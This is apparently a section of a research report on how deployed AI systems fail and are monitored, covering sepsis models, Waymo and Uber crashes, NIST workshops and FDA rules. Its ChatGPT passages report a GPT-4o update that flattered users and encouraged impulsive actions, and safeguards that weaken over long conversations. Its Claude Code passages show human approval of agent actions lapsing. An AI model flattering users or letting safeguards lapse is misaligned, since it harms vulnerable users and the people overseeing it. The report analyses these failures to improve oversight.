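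By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the revised model, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some of those still using the original may have tested it and found it adequate for their patients. But Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them locally, which is complacent when a published evaluation has already found serious problems.

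### Models that age

A model can also lose accuracy without an obvious sign like the surge in sepsis alerts, which came within weeks. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for such losses in 32 datasets. The models predicted the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports, or the next day's closing prices of 11 stocks. The researchers applied four standard kinds of model to each dataset, for 128 combinations.

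They then simulated deployment. They picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and gaps. The measure of ageing was the relative error,

E = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error just after training

If a clinic model's typical error grew from 10 minutes to 15, E would be 225/100 = 2.25.

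Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, although the data had not visibly changed. In a third group, the typical error barely rose but the spread between good and bad predictions widened, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed the decline. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate. An operator therefore cannot tell from drift in the data alone when a model needs retraining.

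The 91% figure is not an estimate of how often deployed systems fail. Airports and stocks account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and airports share weather, holidays and airlines, so the datasets are far from independent. Some of the ageing may also come from a poor match between model and task. A random forest, one of the four kinds of model, averages outcomes from its training data. It cannot predict a price higher than any in that data, so its error has to grow if a stock keeps rising.

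The simulation differs from real use in other ways too. Nobody retrained or repaired the simulated models, as a careful operator would, which exaggerates the decline. The researchers also excluded datasets with sudden jumps, because they wanted to study failures that come without obvious warning, so the simulation leaves out shocks like the one COVID-19 caused. And the simulated predictions had no effect on anyone, whereas a clinic that uses predicted delays to rearrange its appointments changes the delays the model is supposed to predict.

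### Changed images, steady scores

The data can also change while a system's measured performance holds up. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three methods that detect drift by comparing new images with old ones, without labels. They used X-rays from before and after the emergence of COVID-19, along with images in which they had artificially created changes. Their main conclusion was that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect changes in the data. How well the three methods worked depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients they came from.

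A drift alarm can be useful to a hospital even when measured performance has not fallen, because a performance score covers only the diagnoses someone has labelled. For example, a classifier trained before the pandemic to recognise fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart could still recognise both while missing a new disease for which it has no category. Its score on the old categories would not show this, but a drift alarm would at least give the hospital a reason to look at the new images.

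### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls record failures that somebody noticed and reported. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device or removing it from use. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (4.8%). Half of these recalls came within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of their clinical performance.

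That last figure means little without a comparison, since devices that were never recalled may also lack such studies. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly linked to a higher risk of recall. Manufacturers who skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways, so the link does not show that more studies would have prevented the recalls.

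Recalls are also a poor count of failures caused by changed conditions. They include ordinary software faults, while a device that gradually becomes less accurate at one hospital may never prompt a report. Many AI devices are recent, so there has been little time for their problems to be found. A low recall rate therefore doesn't rule out a large number of unnoticed failures. The Michigan evaluation required a hospital that had both the model's scores and the patients' records and was willing to publish an unflattering result.

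### Endoscopists working without AI

Observation can also test Bainbridge's claim that skills fade when a machine does part of the job. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now help by detecting suspected growths in the video. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of quality.

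In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that helps doctors detect growths during colonoscopy, and then randomly assigned examinations to take place with or without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,400 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The share of examinations in which doctors found growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In 1,000 examinations, doctors would therefore find growths in 60 fewer patients, and nobody would notice at the time.

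The random assignment is a strength because doctors could not distort the results of the examinations without AI by reserving the AI for difficult or easy patients. Differences in age and sex do not explain the fall either. The odds ratio was about 0.73 in the raw figures and 0.69 after adjustment for these and other factors, a slightly larger effect.

But the study did not randomise its most important comparison, between the months before and after AI was introduced. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned that other factors might have influenced the findings. The study ran from September to March, so workload, staffing or patients' health could have changed over the winter. A comparison group of centres that never adopted AI would have helped. If detection had also fallen by 4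 points at those centres over the same months, AI could account for only 2 of the 6 points.

Even if AI caused the fall, the reason is unclear. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, but they could more quickly lose a habit, such as searching every fold of the bowel instead of waiting for the system to mark something. The detection rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. Retraining would address a lost skill, but regular sessions without AI might be enough to restore a habit.

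By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who work with such systems learn from them. The Polish result is therefore best read as a reason to measure doctors' unassisted performance at more centres and for longer, with a comparison group.

### Logs of people supervising a coding agent

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for users. At the time of Anthropic's study, users had to approve each action by default but could choose to approve everything automatically. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used logs to examine how these choices change with experience.

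New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions or more. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user. The median turn was 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

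Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users supervise, from checking every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something seems wrong. This would be a sensible way to divide attention, and the rise in interruptions counts against the simplest account of complacency, in which people stop watching.

However, some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, whereas a user who has switched to automatic approval has to interrupt it. The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have left long before reaching that number,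 which would shift the average even if no individual's behaviour changed.

Above all, the logs record what users did but not whether they were right. An interruption may have prevented a serious mistake or stopped correct work, and an action that went through may have contained an error nobody found. Without knowing which actions were correct, researchers cannot say whether people checked less than they should have.

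Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they do not have the logs, which is also why few others could have done the study.

A later product announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. That rate could be appropriate if nearly all the requests are harmless. To test whether people would refuse a harmful one, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that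 replaces manual approval, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Still, the decline is consistent with people checking less after a long run of harmless requests.

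## Investigations of failures in driverless cars and chatbots

A field study can show how a system performs across thousands of cases, but it seldom explains a particular failure. After a serious failure, investigators or the company responsible sometimes publish a detailed account of what the system did and what people knew at the time. These accounts can show whether the inputs or the system had changed, whether the system detected the hazard, and whether anyone was complacent.

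### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car at about 44 mph, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber gave the NTSB the car's sensor data and video.

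The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from where objects of that class usually go. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it.

Two design choices undermined these predictions. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the person consistently in this case.

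| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
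| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard emergency braking to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, although no alert told her to. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

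The delay probably mattered less than the failed predictions. By a rough calculation from the NTSB figures, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. Uber also limited how quickly the brakes could build up force, so even without the delay the car would have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software predicted her path correctly, braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

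The car, a Volvo, also came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate test with a real car and a dummy, the system also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

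The inputs had not shifted in any obvious way. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and people do cross streets away from crosswalks. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in one day, though a nearby concert may have raised the number. Uber even trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. People at Uber had therefore foreseen the hazard and prepared operators for it, but the software's design made no allowance for it.

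### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety practices among the contributing factors.

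The NTSB calls the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, citing the kind of laboratory research described earlier. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, enough time to find it reliable. But the investigators measured her gaze only on the final trip and found no evidence that Uber had reviewed recordings of her earlier ones. She may have watched the road less as her trust grew, or she may have used her phone from the start.

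Uber could have found out, because every car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one so that it could put more cars on the road. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator did both jobs, using a simpler tablet to record events. A second person could have spotted the woman, and would also have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

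Past results could have reassured the company. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents during automated driving from September 2016 until the fatal crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips on the Tempe route without hitting a pedestrian would still be compatible with a rate of about one pedestrian hit per 17,000 trips. Trips with two people in the car are also weak evidence about the risk with one.

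However, the NTSB does not report that Uber relied on this record. It found that Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The failure was therefore broader than organisational complacency, because nobody at Uber had the job of looking for new ways the system could fail. After the crash, Uber created a safety department, put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

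### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In the autumn of 2025, some of them drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal in every US state. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety.

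Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from obstructing "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and move it on while the bus was still showing its stop signals. According to Waymo, the features had not caused this problem before the release.

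The inputs to the priority-vehicle features had shifted because they depended on predictions from another part of the software. There was no covariate or concept shift in the outside world, since neither the buses nor the law had changed. A rule can work for years with one predictor and fail with a better one, which is another reason to follow D'Amour and colleagues' advice to repeat stress tests on every new version, including tests of parts that nobody has changed.

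Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on. Engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the fault in October. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and later formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

A fault this rare is hard to find through ordinary driving. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to a separate NHTSA document from October 2025. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, test cars would have to drive about 3.6 million miles in ordinary traffic to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such event. The true rate was probably higher, since police do not see every violation. Staged tests with a stopped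 school bus could have revealed the fault much sooner, provided they included the traffic conditions that triggered it. The recall report does not describe Waymo's tests before the August release.

Waymo's explanation may not cover every incident. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases that school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it of a fix, according to The Robot Report. In one case, a student was still in the road. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta and a 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

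The district had asked Waymo to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reports, and said it was confident that its recent fixes were sufficient. A temporary pause would have meant fewer rides, but it would have protected children while the company checked whether the fix worked. Waymo's refusal is the strongest evidence of organisational complacency in the case, although the company had noticed the first failures through its own monitoring.

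### Whether the school-bus fix worked

The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 and has not yet determined their cause. In one January case, a car stopped behind a school bus but drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*. If that account is right, the car handed a doubtful decision to a person, who got it wrong.

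In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

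The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose 20 incidents occurred in the nine weeks between the faulty release and the fix, and the fix then cut the weekly rate by two thirds. About 27 more would occur over the next 36 school weeks, which is 57% of the total. Judging the fix requires the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period. The total number of incidents is not public, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Even if the rate fell sharply, it would still be unclear why incidents continued after a fix that was supposed to remove their cause.

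Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because the months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a police officer or camera to record the violation. Still, if the cars had kept failing at the previous autumn's rate, they would probably have received citations in the spring or at the start of the new school year.

The company also points to its overall safety record, telling CBS News in December 2025 that its cars had a fifth as many injury-related crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, and how much they show depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not settle the question about buses, because cars with an excellent average record can still do badly in one rare situation, as the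 referral classifier did on rural letters before they became common.

### Floods and a blackout

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected that the water might be too deep to drive through, slowed and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads.

The input was unusual, but the car recognised it as dangerous, so a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have prevented this failure. The car had the warning signal that Amodei and colleagues called for, but did not respond cautiously enough. The recall report does not explain why the car kept going. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

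The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. The weakness may have existed for four years without causing a reported incident because the cars rarely encountered deep water on fast roads. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This response was quick and didn't require engineers to fully understand the fault, but it depends on forecasting where floods will occur. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

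A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic lights across part of the city, and Waymo taxis stopped at the dark signals. Some cars asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and these requests piled up. According to Head Topics, the stopped cars blocked streets and delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

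Each car cautiously stopped and asked a person for help, as safety researchers often recommend. But a distribution shift can make many systems uncertain at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Before the outage, staff would have been idle half the time, so the company could not have seen from their normal workload that it had too few of them.

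Because doubtful cases may not arrive independently, an operator can test what happens when many requests arrive together, or give cars a safe action that does not require an answer, such as pulling over.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The incidents occurred in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The NHTSA notice says the cars could continue at speed inside a closed zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid these zones.

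The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Soon afterwards, a taxi tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic to close a road, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

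In November, Waymo issued another recall over closed lanes and a separate one for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem with a software update, but its immediate remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

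Road works are a common form of distribution shift for a driverless car, because they change a familiar road from one day to the next. The first incidents in April may have surprised Waymo, but by October the company had already issued a recall over the problem, so the later incidents involved a known hazard. They suggest that Waymo allowed freeway driving before it had a reliable solution, though the published account does not cover what changed between June and October or what evidence the company had that the cars were ready.

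### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

A software change caused Waymo's school-bus fault, and an update also caused one of the best-documented chatbot failures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

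Developers refine a chatbot's model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to produce more answers with high scores. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

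An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If user feedback counts for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours the flattering one.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people also seemed to like it. This result was weaker evidence than it appeared because the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please users would do well on those measures. The test could therefore miss the same problems as the training signal.

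Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. After watching early use for two days, it decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

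OpenAI's decision resembles automation bias, because the company followed favourable metrics despite contrary evidence from its testers. But testers may also doubt updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not report how often this happens. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers doubt 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 bad ones and 18 good ones, so about 31% of the doubted updates would be bad. A vague doubt would then be a good reason to delay an update and find out what was bothering the testers, but not to cancel it.

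The inputs may also have shifted over a longer period. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medicine, whereas it is only annoying in a conversation about a spreadsheet.

### Safeguards in long conversations

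ChatGPT's safeguards can also weaken without an update. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that the safeguards are more reliable in short, common exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intention, but after many messages give an answer that violates that training.

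Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the model were equally reliable in every reply. If each reply independently had a 0.1% chance of violating the safeguards, a conversation with 10 replies would have a 1% chance of containing a violation, and one with 500 replies would have a 39% chance. OpenAI describes a worse problem, in which the chance of a violation in each reply can also rise as the conversation gets longer.

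A long conversation is an unusual input because the model responds to everything it and the user have already written. A user in distress might also reasonably trust the system more after many helpful replies, just when it is becoming less reliable. Testing only short conversations would miss both effects. A separate classifier meant to block harmful answers also failed sometimes because it underestimated how serious the content was.

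OpenAI did not publish failure rates for conversations of different lengths, so the size of the problem in 2025 is unclear. It later claimed in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. How many failures remain depends on the rate before the update. If 10% of responses had fallen short, 2–3.5% still would, and if 1% had, 0.2–0.35% would.

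More recently, OpenAI tested summaries that keep safety-relevant context available to the model. GPT-5.5 Instant's performance improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These are the company's own tests, but they address the right problem, because signs of danger may be spread across many messages that each look harmless.

### Detection without a safe response

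The table compares the cases. Its last column lists decisions that might indicate complacency, because none of these accounts directly measured how much anyone's vigilance had declined.

| Case | Shift in inputs | Change to the system | Detection of the hazard | Possible complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | No clear shift | One operator instead of two | Detected an object but mispredicted its path | The operator watched a show, and Uber rarely checked operators |
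| School buses | None outside the car | New prediction method | Cars slowed or stopped, then drove on | Waymo declined to pause service near schools |
| Flooded road | Deep water on a fast road | None known | Detected the water and slowed | None evident |
| Blackout | Dark signals across the city | None known | Cars stopped and asked for help | Waymo may have planned for too few requests |
| Closed freeway lanes | Road works | Unclear | Cars entered closed lanes | Failures recurred after a recall |
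| GPT-4o update | Growing use for personal advice | New reward signals | Testers had vague doubts | OpenAI trusted good metrics |
| Long conversations | More messages than in common exchanges | None needed | Classifier sometimes underestimated severity | Unclear |

Distribution shift in the strict sense explains only some of these failures. The school-bus fault and the problems with the GPT-4o update came from changes that developers made themselves. The developers knew when those changes would happen, so they had a better opportunity to test for faults than an operator facing an unpredictable shift.

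In the flood, blackout and school-bus cases, the cars detected something relevant before they failed. Most of the experiments described earlier concern detection, but these cars also needed a safe action to take. In the blackout, that action had to work even if thousands of other cars needed it too.

Some failures come from false assumptions about the tests themselves. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which they had wrongly believed that test environments were isolated from outside systems.

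### Why cases cannot give rates

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail. For the school-bus fault, the opportunities would be all the stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered. For long chatbot conversations, they would be all the conversations of each length that involved someone at risk. The companies have much of this information, but their published accounts do not include it.

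The count of failures is also incomplete. A school bus's camera may record a driverless car passing the bus, but a user who receives harmful advice from a chatbot in private may never report it. The published cases therefore overrepresent failures that are visible, harmful or embarrassing. Seven cases involving three companies cannot show whether driverless cars fail more often than chatbots, or whether complacency causes more failures than faulty software.

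A single case also does not show what would have happened with a human driver. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she climbed out of a car in a line of traffic. Head Topics reports that the taxi was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and that she had minor injuries. A human driver might have hit her harder, or might have expected children to appear and driven more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was driving cautiously enough.

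OpenAI's staff had to weigh testers' unease about GPT-4o against favourable results, without knowing that the model would prove sycophantic. Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Uber's 18 phone violations were a more specific warning, because phone use later contributed to the crash.

The accounts also differ in independence. The NTSB had access to Uber's data and could check the operator's statements against other records. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and her streaming account had been playing a show. Waymo and OpenAI explained their own failures, Waymo in its recall reports and OpenAI in its accounts of ChatGPT's failures. Both companies admitted mistakes that outsiders could not have explained in such detail, but nobody outside the companies has checked their explanations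 against the data.

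## What practitioners report and what regulators require

Accident investigations start after something has visibly gone wrong. Researchers have therefore asked the people responsible for AI systems how their organisations monitor the ones that seem to be working.

### What practitioners told NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, held three online workshops on monitoring deployed AI in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, including AI developers, companies that use AI, evaluators and academics, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what the participants said. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers.

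They sorted the remarks and papers into six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether a system still works as intended), operations (whether its service is consistent), human factors (how people interact with it), security (whether it resists attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows the rules), and large-scale impacts (how it affects society). Most problems caused by distribution shift belong under functionality.

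Participants complained that they had no agreed standards for monitoring. One said it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline for performance, and wanted thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. Without a baseline, the health service in the referral example could measure 87% accuracy and not know that it had fallen from 95%.

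Some participants were also unsure what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. They asked who was responsible for repairs and who had the power to act. Even accurate detection of a shift protects no one unless someone is required to respond.

Participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude among AI companies, even where mistakes have serious consequences. They also said companies have little reason to report incidents, and that customers who see no need for monitoring will not pay for it. One warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence".

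Only that last remark describes organisational complacency. A company that skips monitoring to keep up with its competitors may know the risk. Evidence of past failures might persuade a complacent company to monitor its systems more closely, but a company under competitive pressure may need a rule that also binds its rivals.

Responsibility is also split between companies. Participants who buy AI products said they struggled to keep up with their suppliers' rapid releases. Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. A hospital may therefore not know when a developer has changed its model, and the developer may not know when the hospital's patient population has changed.

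Rao and colleagues suggest that monitoring human factors is relatively underexplored. The topic took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and they list six problems in this category, more than in any other. One is how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system, which would include automation complacency.

The comparison with the literature is shaky, because the researchers counted individual remarks from the workshops but whole papers from the literature. A paper with a single mention of human factors counted as much as one devoted to the subject, and the same paper could count in several categories. The number of problems is also only a rough guide, since the researchers moved many security problems to a general list.

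The counts also do not measure how common any problem is. NIST invited people to the two smaller workshops for their expertise and asked them directly about gaps and barriers. Its staff took notes instead of recording the discussions. Ten remarks about missing standards might come from three people, and a problem that everyone takes for granted might not come up at all. The workshops are a good source of explanations for poor monitoring, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of organisations monitor poorly.

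### How many hospitals test their models

In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey to study how US hospitals use predictive models. They analysed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals (39% of 65%) therefore used models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

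Hospitals were more likely to report testing models locally if they had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. But 79% of the hospitals that used models got some from the company that supplied their patient-record software. A hospital that tests such a model can alert other users to a flaw in it, as the University of Michigan did when it evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model. That test cannot show that the patients at a small independent hospital have changed, so the hospitals least likely to test locally are also the least protected by tests done elsewhere.

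The share of hospitals that would notice a decline is probably lower than 61%. A single test at installation counts as a local evaluation, but it cannot detect later changes. The survey also relied on hospitals' descriptions of their own practices, and hospitals that did not respond may test less.

ASTP's later *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), from the technology policy office of the US health department, found that most hospitals with predictive AI did some monitoring after installation, but fewer monitored all or most of their models. A hospital that monitors only one of its ten models would count as doing some monitoring. ASTP also reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before.

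Three quarters of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating their models. This may provide a second check, or each group may assume that another is doing the work. The survey does not show which happens, but the NIST participants who asked who could act on a problem had reason to worry about the second possibility.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulation can discourage manufacturers from fixing a model whose performance has begun to decline. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If retraining a model would require another application, the manufacturer has a reason to delay it.

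In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another route, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from more types of camera.
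- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the pass mark for each test in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

These are recommendations, so manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA issued a further final version in August 2025.

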